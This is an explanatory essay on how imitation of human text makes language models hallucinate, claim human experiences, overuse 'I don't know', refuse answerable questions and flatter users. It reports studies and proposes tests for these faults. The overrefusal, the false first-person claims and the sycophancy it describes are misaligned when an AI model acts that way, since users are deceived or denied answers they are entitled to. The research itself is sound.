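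Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that training after the base stage makes models more truthful. This is the best available evidence for adding a truth-related reward, although it compares different models rather than one model with and without the reward.

High multiple-choice scores should be interpreted with some caution. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original version of the benchmark without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer. Nearly all models did better on the new version than the old, so they probably hadn't been relying on the old one's flaws. But the new version has a similar weakness. According to *Judging by the cover*, a classifier can separate its true and false answers using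 six surface features, including word count, hedging and negations.

Having the model write its own answers avoids this problem. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) found that scores from an LLM judge agreed with human judgements more closely than multiple-choice scores did. A developer looking for imitative falsehoods can also write matched control questions. A model that fails a question about a misconception but answers its control correctly has probably learned the misconception from people.

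### Going beyond the source

*On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) examined both models' replies and the human replies they learned from, which TruthfulQA doesn't include. It used three sets of conversations in which speakers received a short text about the topic. Two linguists judged whether the text supported each reply, for 200 human replies from each set and then 200 replies from each of several models trained on that set.

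A reply counted as going beyond the source if any part of it lacked support, even if it was true. The table also gives the share of replies that both had support in the source and fitted the conversation. CTRL is a version of GPT-2 trained with labels that steer it towards objective statements taken from the source.

| Replies | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, beyond the source | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
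| GPT-2, beyond the source | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| CTRL, beyond the source | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |
| People, supported and fitting | 24.1% | 16.2% | 22.9% |
| GPT-2, supported and fitting | 11.7% | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| CTRL, supported and fitting | 19.5% | 13.5% | 12.1% |

More than half of the unsupported human replies mainly shared opinions, feelings or experiences, which is normal in conversation, so the human figures are less alarming than they look. A simulated user should do the same. But the human replies are a poor training target for an assistant that is supposed to answer from a document, even if the speakers were honest.

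GPT-2 went beyond the source 15 to 19 percentage points more often than people did, too large a difference to be chance. These totals understate the change, because GPT-2's replies were also more often entirely unsupported. On Wizard of Wikipedia, 66.0% of its replies were entirely unsupported, compared with only 19.7% of replies from people, who usually mixed supported and unsupported material. For example, a person might share a fact about a band from the text and add that they love the band, whereas GPT-2 would more often leave out the fact.

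Dziri and colleagues say that the models amplify the fault, but the sampling method may also contribute. They generated replies with nucleus sampling at a cut-off of 0.6, which removes the least likely tokens at each step. If remarks such as "I love that band" are more predictable than facts from the source, this cut-off would favour them. Dziri and colleagues suspect the opposite, that sampling leads the model away from a correct reply to which it gives the highest probability. Scoring both unrestricted samples and replies generated by always taking the most probable token would help settle the question.

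Labelling the training replies reduced unsupported statements, with CTRL going beyond the source less than half as often as GPT-2 on Wizard of Wikipedia. But 42.0% of CTRL's replies were supported by the source without fitting the conversation, compared with 8.5% of people's. Most of these CTRL replies copied large parts of the source without adapting them to what the other speaker had said. On all three datasets, CTRL still gave more replies that were both supported and fitting than GPT-2 did, though fewer than people did. A developer who measures only unsupported statements would overestimate the improvement.

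### "I've got a cat too"

An assistant can say something false by repeating a statement that was true when a person made it. In one of Gandhi and colleagues' examples, someone says their cat ran away and they still hope she'll come back. The person in the data replied "I hope she does" and asked whether they would ever get another pet. The model trained with hidden reasoning wrote, "I'm sorry to hear that. I've got a cat too. She's very cute."

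Gandhi and colleagues present this as a success, and for a model that simulates people it mostly is, though praising your own cat to someone who has lost theirs is a little tactless. Many people have cats and mention them in conversations like this one, so a user simulator can claim to own one as long as it doesn't later say that it has never had a pet. If an assistant wrote the same reply, it would be lying to someone who was upset, or at least telling them something false.

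The clearest cases are answers to questions about what the speaker is. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-J whether it was an artificial intelligence, it answered, "I am not an artificial intelligence." That statement would be true for nearly everyone who has ever written an answer to that question.

Fact-checking the training conversations won't find this fault, because the original speakers did have cats. The developer has to check whether each first-person statement would still be true if the assistant made it. Claims about a body, a family, a job or yesterday's lunch are easy to find. "I know how you feel" is harder to classify, and some users dislike such claims from an assistant even when nobody can prove them false.

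Rewarding an assistant for passing as human makes the fault worse. If one person in five mentions their own pet and the assistant never does, a discriminator can learn that replies mentioning a pet come from humans. Adversarial training will then reward the assistant for inventing a pet.

A developer can delete such statements from the training replies or rewrite them. "I've got a cat too" might become "People often get very attached to their cats", which keeps some of the sympathy. CTRL offers some evidence that steering can help. Its training discouraged first-person pronouns, and its unsupported replies were mostly impersonal statements rather than the opinions and experiences that GPT-2 produced. Dziri and colleagues didn't check whether CTRL stopped making false claims about itself. An assistant also can't avoid the word "I" altogether.

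### Copying people who know more than the model

In the three-reply example, taking P from experts made the helpful model the closer match. Expert replies can cause a different problem if they contain facts the model hasn't learned. Suppose experts writing short biographies always give the person's correct year of birth. A model that hasn't learned the year still has to predict one. If fifty years are equally likely given what it has learned, its best prediction gives each a probability of 2%. The model learns to state a year every time, as the experts do, and is wrong 98% of the time.

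A model trained to match experts' conversation makes claims as often as they do but is right less often. When the model lacks the knowledge to answer, "I don't know" would be the honest reply, but it never appears in the training data because the experts did know. The better informed the experts are, the more claims the model has to copy without the knowledge to support them.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested this with 3,468 opening exchanges from Open Assistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers and other online contributors. They removed claims that the base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, couldn't recall:

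1. GPT-5-mini splits each reply into separate claims.
2. It writes five questions about each factual claim.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. A claim counts as known if at least two questions produce an answer that supports it and no more than two produce one that contradicts it.
5. GPT-5-mini rewrites the reply without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little remains.

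About 79% of the factual claims counted as known. The researchers then trained the base model on the rewritten replies and asked it for biographies of 500 people. The table compares this method, called Recall Rewrite, with ordinary fine-tuning and with a simpler filter that removes claims the base model assigns a low probability.

| Training replies | Refusals | Claims that Wikipedia supported | Supported share of claims |
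|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Low-probability claims removed | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

These figures imply that Recall Rewrite cut unsupported claims from about 9,000 to about 2,000. It also lost half of the supported ones, mainly because the model refused to write about half of the people. The simpler filter removed fewer errors but kept almost all the true claims, so a developer who wants an informative assistant might reasonably prefer it.

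Recall Rewrite also made the model refuse questions it should have answered. One test makes real questions unanswerable by replacing their nouns with invented ones, then checks whether the model refuses to answer. After Recall Rewrite, the model refused 79% of the unanswerable questions, up from 51%. The published precision and recall figures imply that it also refused 47% of the answerable ones, up from 24%, and a user would see many of those refusals as evasions.

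A controlled experiment by Becker and colleagues gives stronger evidence about the cause. They kept the prompts and the number of refusals in the training data fixed, and changed only the share of factual claims that the base model knew. When the base model knew all the claims, 51.8% of the trained model's biographical claims were supported. This fell to 39.5% when the base model knew half of them and 39.1% when it knew none. Removing only some of the unknown claims from the training data may therefore achieve little.

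The number of refusals changed even more. When all claims were known, the model refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies, compared with 13 when half were known and 4 when none were. All three versions were trained on the same number of refusals. Perhaps refusals teach a model to recognise the limits of its knowledge only if the other examples stay within those limits. The experiment used one small model, and the replies with all claims known also contained more claims on average, so the exact numbers may not apply in other settings.

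In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation, arguing that new facts interfere with facts already stored in the model. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it couldn't, then tested it on other facts it could recall before the training. Accuracy on those other facts fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak as the model learned the new facts, but stayed stable when they trained only on facts the model could already recall.

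Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had realistic names, such as Bergadena, and others had random labels, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. A million facts with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while the random labels never lowered it by more than 4. If the model had simply learned to guess, both kinds of facts should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts. Instead, names that resembled real cities seem to have disturbed what the model had stored about those cities.

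Their remedy is a KL penalty that keeps the model close to a copy of itself briefly trained on known facts. This reduced the loss of accuracy from about 15 percentage points to 2, with almost no effect on learning. On a more ordinary set of instructions, the loss of accuracy fell from 7.4 to 1.7 points, and the quality of the model's answers didn't decline.

The two explanations are compatible, because the studies measure different failures. Kaplan and colleagues count mistakes on questions the model used to answer correctly. Becker and colleagues also count invented details about people the model never knew much about. Interference alone doesn't easily explain why one of their models refused 214 biographies and another only 13. Using a KL penalty to protect old facts wouldn't necessarily teach a model to admit when it doesn't know something.

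Neither remedy removes human misconceptions in general. Recall Rewrite raised the score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA only from 54.4 to 55.5. This small gain makes sense because a base model can consistently recall a popular misconception, which the method then treats as known. Removing misconceptions requires checking claims against external evidence as well as the model's memory.

### "I don't know"

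The more common complaint about early chatbots was that they said "I don't know" far too often. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a chatbot on film subtitles in which 0.45% of sentences contained "I don't know". Four stock phrases made up 32% of its replies to lines from film scripts: "Oh my god", "I don't think that is a good idea", "I don't know" and a longer version about not knowing what the other speaker meant. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, but the chatbot clearly used stock phrases much more often than the films did.

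Most of this probably came from how replies were selected. Suppose 5% of film characters answer "What is your name?" with "I don't know", and the other 95% give 95 different names, each 1% of the time. A model that matches these frequencies and samples its replies will say "I don't know" 5% of the time. A system that searches for the most probable reply will say it every time, because each name is less common.

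Li and colleagues' chatbot behaved much like this, rating "I don't know" as the best answer to that question, well ahead of "My name is Robert" and "My name is John". In a related experiment with Twitter conversations, they compared two ways of searching for a probable reply. One kept 200 partial replies at every step, and the other took only the most probable next word. The more thorough search produced less varied text. Distinct two-word phrases made up 10.7% of the total, compared with 14.8% for the simpler method.

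Li and colleagues didn't test sampling, arguing that it would only add noise to an inadequate objective. This criticism seems misplaced if the objective is to talk as people do, because a model reproduces human proportions by sampling, as it did for common words in the unlikelihood-training experiments. But a weak model's samples can be incoherent, so they had a practical reason to look for one good reply.

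Their remedy favours replies that are specific to the message. For a message x, they choose the reply y with the highest

ln Q(y | x) − λ ln Q(y),

where Q(y) is the reply's probability without any message, and λ sets the penalty for replies that are common everywhere. With λ at 1, the score is the *pointwise mutual information* between the message and the reply, which measures how much more likely the message makes the reply.

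Suppose "I don't know" makes up 0.5% of all messages and "My name is John" makes up 0.01%. After the question about a name, the first is ten times as likely as usual and the second a hundred times as likely. With λ at 1, they score ln 10 = 2.3 and ln 100 = 4.6, so the system gives a name. It would do so for any λ above about 0.41.

By Bayes' rule, the system can choose the same reply by maximising

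(1 − λ) ln Q(y | x) + λ ln Q(x | y).

The second term measures how well the reply predicts the message. "My name is John" strongly suggests that someone asked for a name, while "I don't know" could follow almost any question. Li and colleagues trained a second model to make this backward prediction and used it to reorder a list of likely replies. They also tried the first formula but applied the penalty only to the opening words, because penalising every common phrase sometimes produced ungrammatical sentences. Neither version changes the original chatbot's training.

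The reordered replies were more varied and more relevant. On Twitter conversations, the share of distinct two-word phrases rose from 10.7% to 27.0%. Judges also preferred these replies to the chatbot's usual ones. But Li and colleagues had told the judges to favour replies specific to the conversation, which the method was designed to produce. The preference therefore shows that the method works as intended, but it doesn't show that people would find the chatbot more helpful.

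The formula penalises common replies, whether or not they are true. When asked "How old are you?", the original subtitle chatbot said "I don't know", and one using the mutual-information score said "Twenty-eight." The second reply is livelier, but it replaces an evasion with an invented personal detail, since a chatbot has no such age. The same penalty could discourage an assistant from admitting that it can't recall someone's year of birth.

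A user simulator should say "I don't know" as often as people do, and the developer should try ordinary sampling before changing the objective. How often an assistant should say it depends on which questions it can answer. A useful test mixes questions the assistant can answer with questions it can't, and counts refusals separately for each. If it refuses both equally often, it has learned to use the phrase regardless of whether it can answer.

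### Agreeing with offensive remarks and flattering the user

Lin and colleagues compare imitative falsehoods to offensive language because an offensive statement can also be more likely in the training text than a harmless alternative. In conversation, a model can learn to agree with offensive remarks even if it never makes them unprompted.

The way people decide whether to reply could make this worse. Suppose a hundred people read an insulting comment online. Ten agree with it, and five of them reply to say so. The other ninety disapprove, but only three of them reply. Five of the eight replies agree with the comment, so a model that matches the replies perfectly will agree 62.5% of the time, although only 10% of readers did.

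To find this fault, a developer can compare how often the model agrees with offensive comments and with harmless comments on the same subjects, then measure the same rates in the human replies. Removing the human replies that agree with offensive comments would leave the model few examples of what to say instead, so the developer could also add replies from people who object politely or change the subject. Labelling each reply's stance, much as CTRL's training labels replies by their support in the source, might also work, but Dziri and colleagues didn't test labels for this purpose.

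People also praise a friend's poem to avoid hurting the friend, and a model can learn to do the same. A developer can test for this by showing an assistant the same poem twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and comparing the verdicts. Training against a discriminator that learned from ordinary conversation wouldn't remove the difference, because people would also be kinder about a friend's poem than a stranger's.
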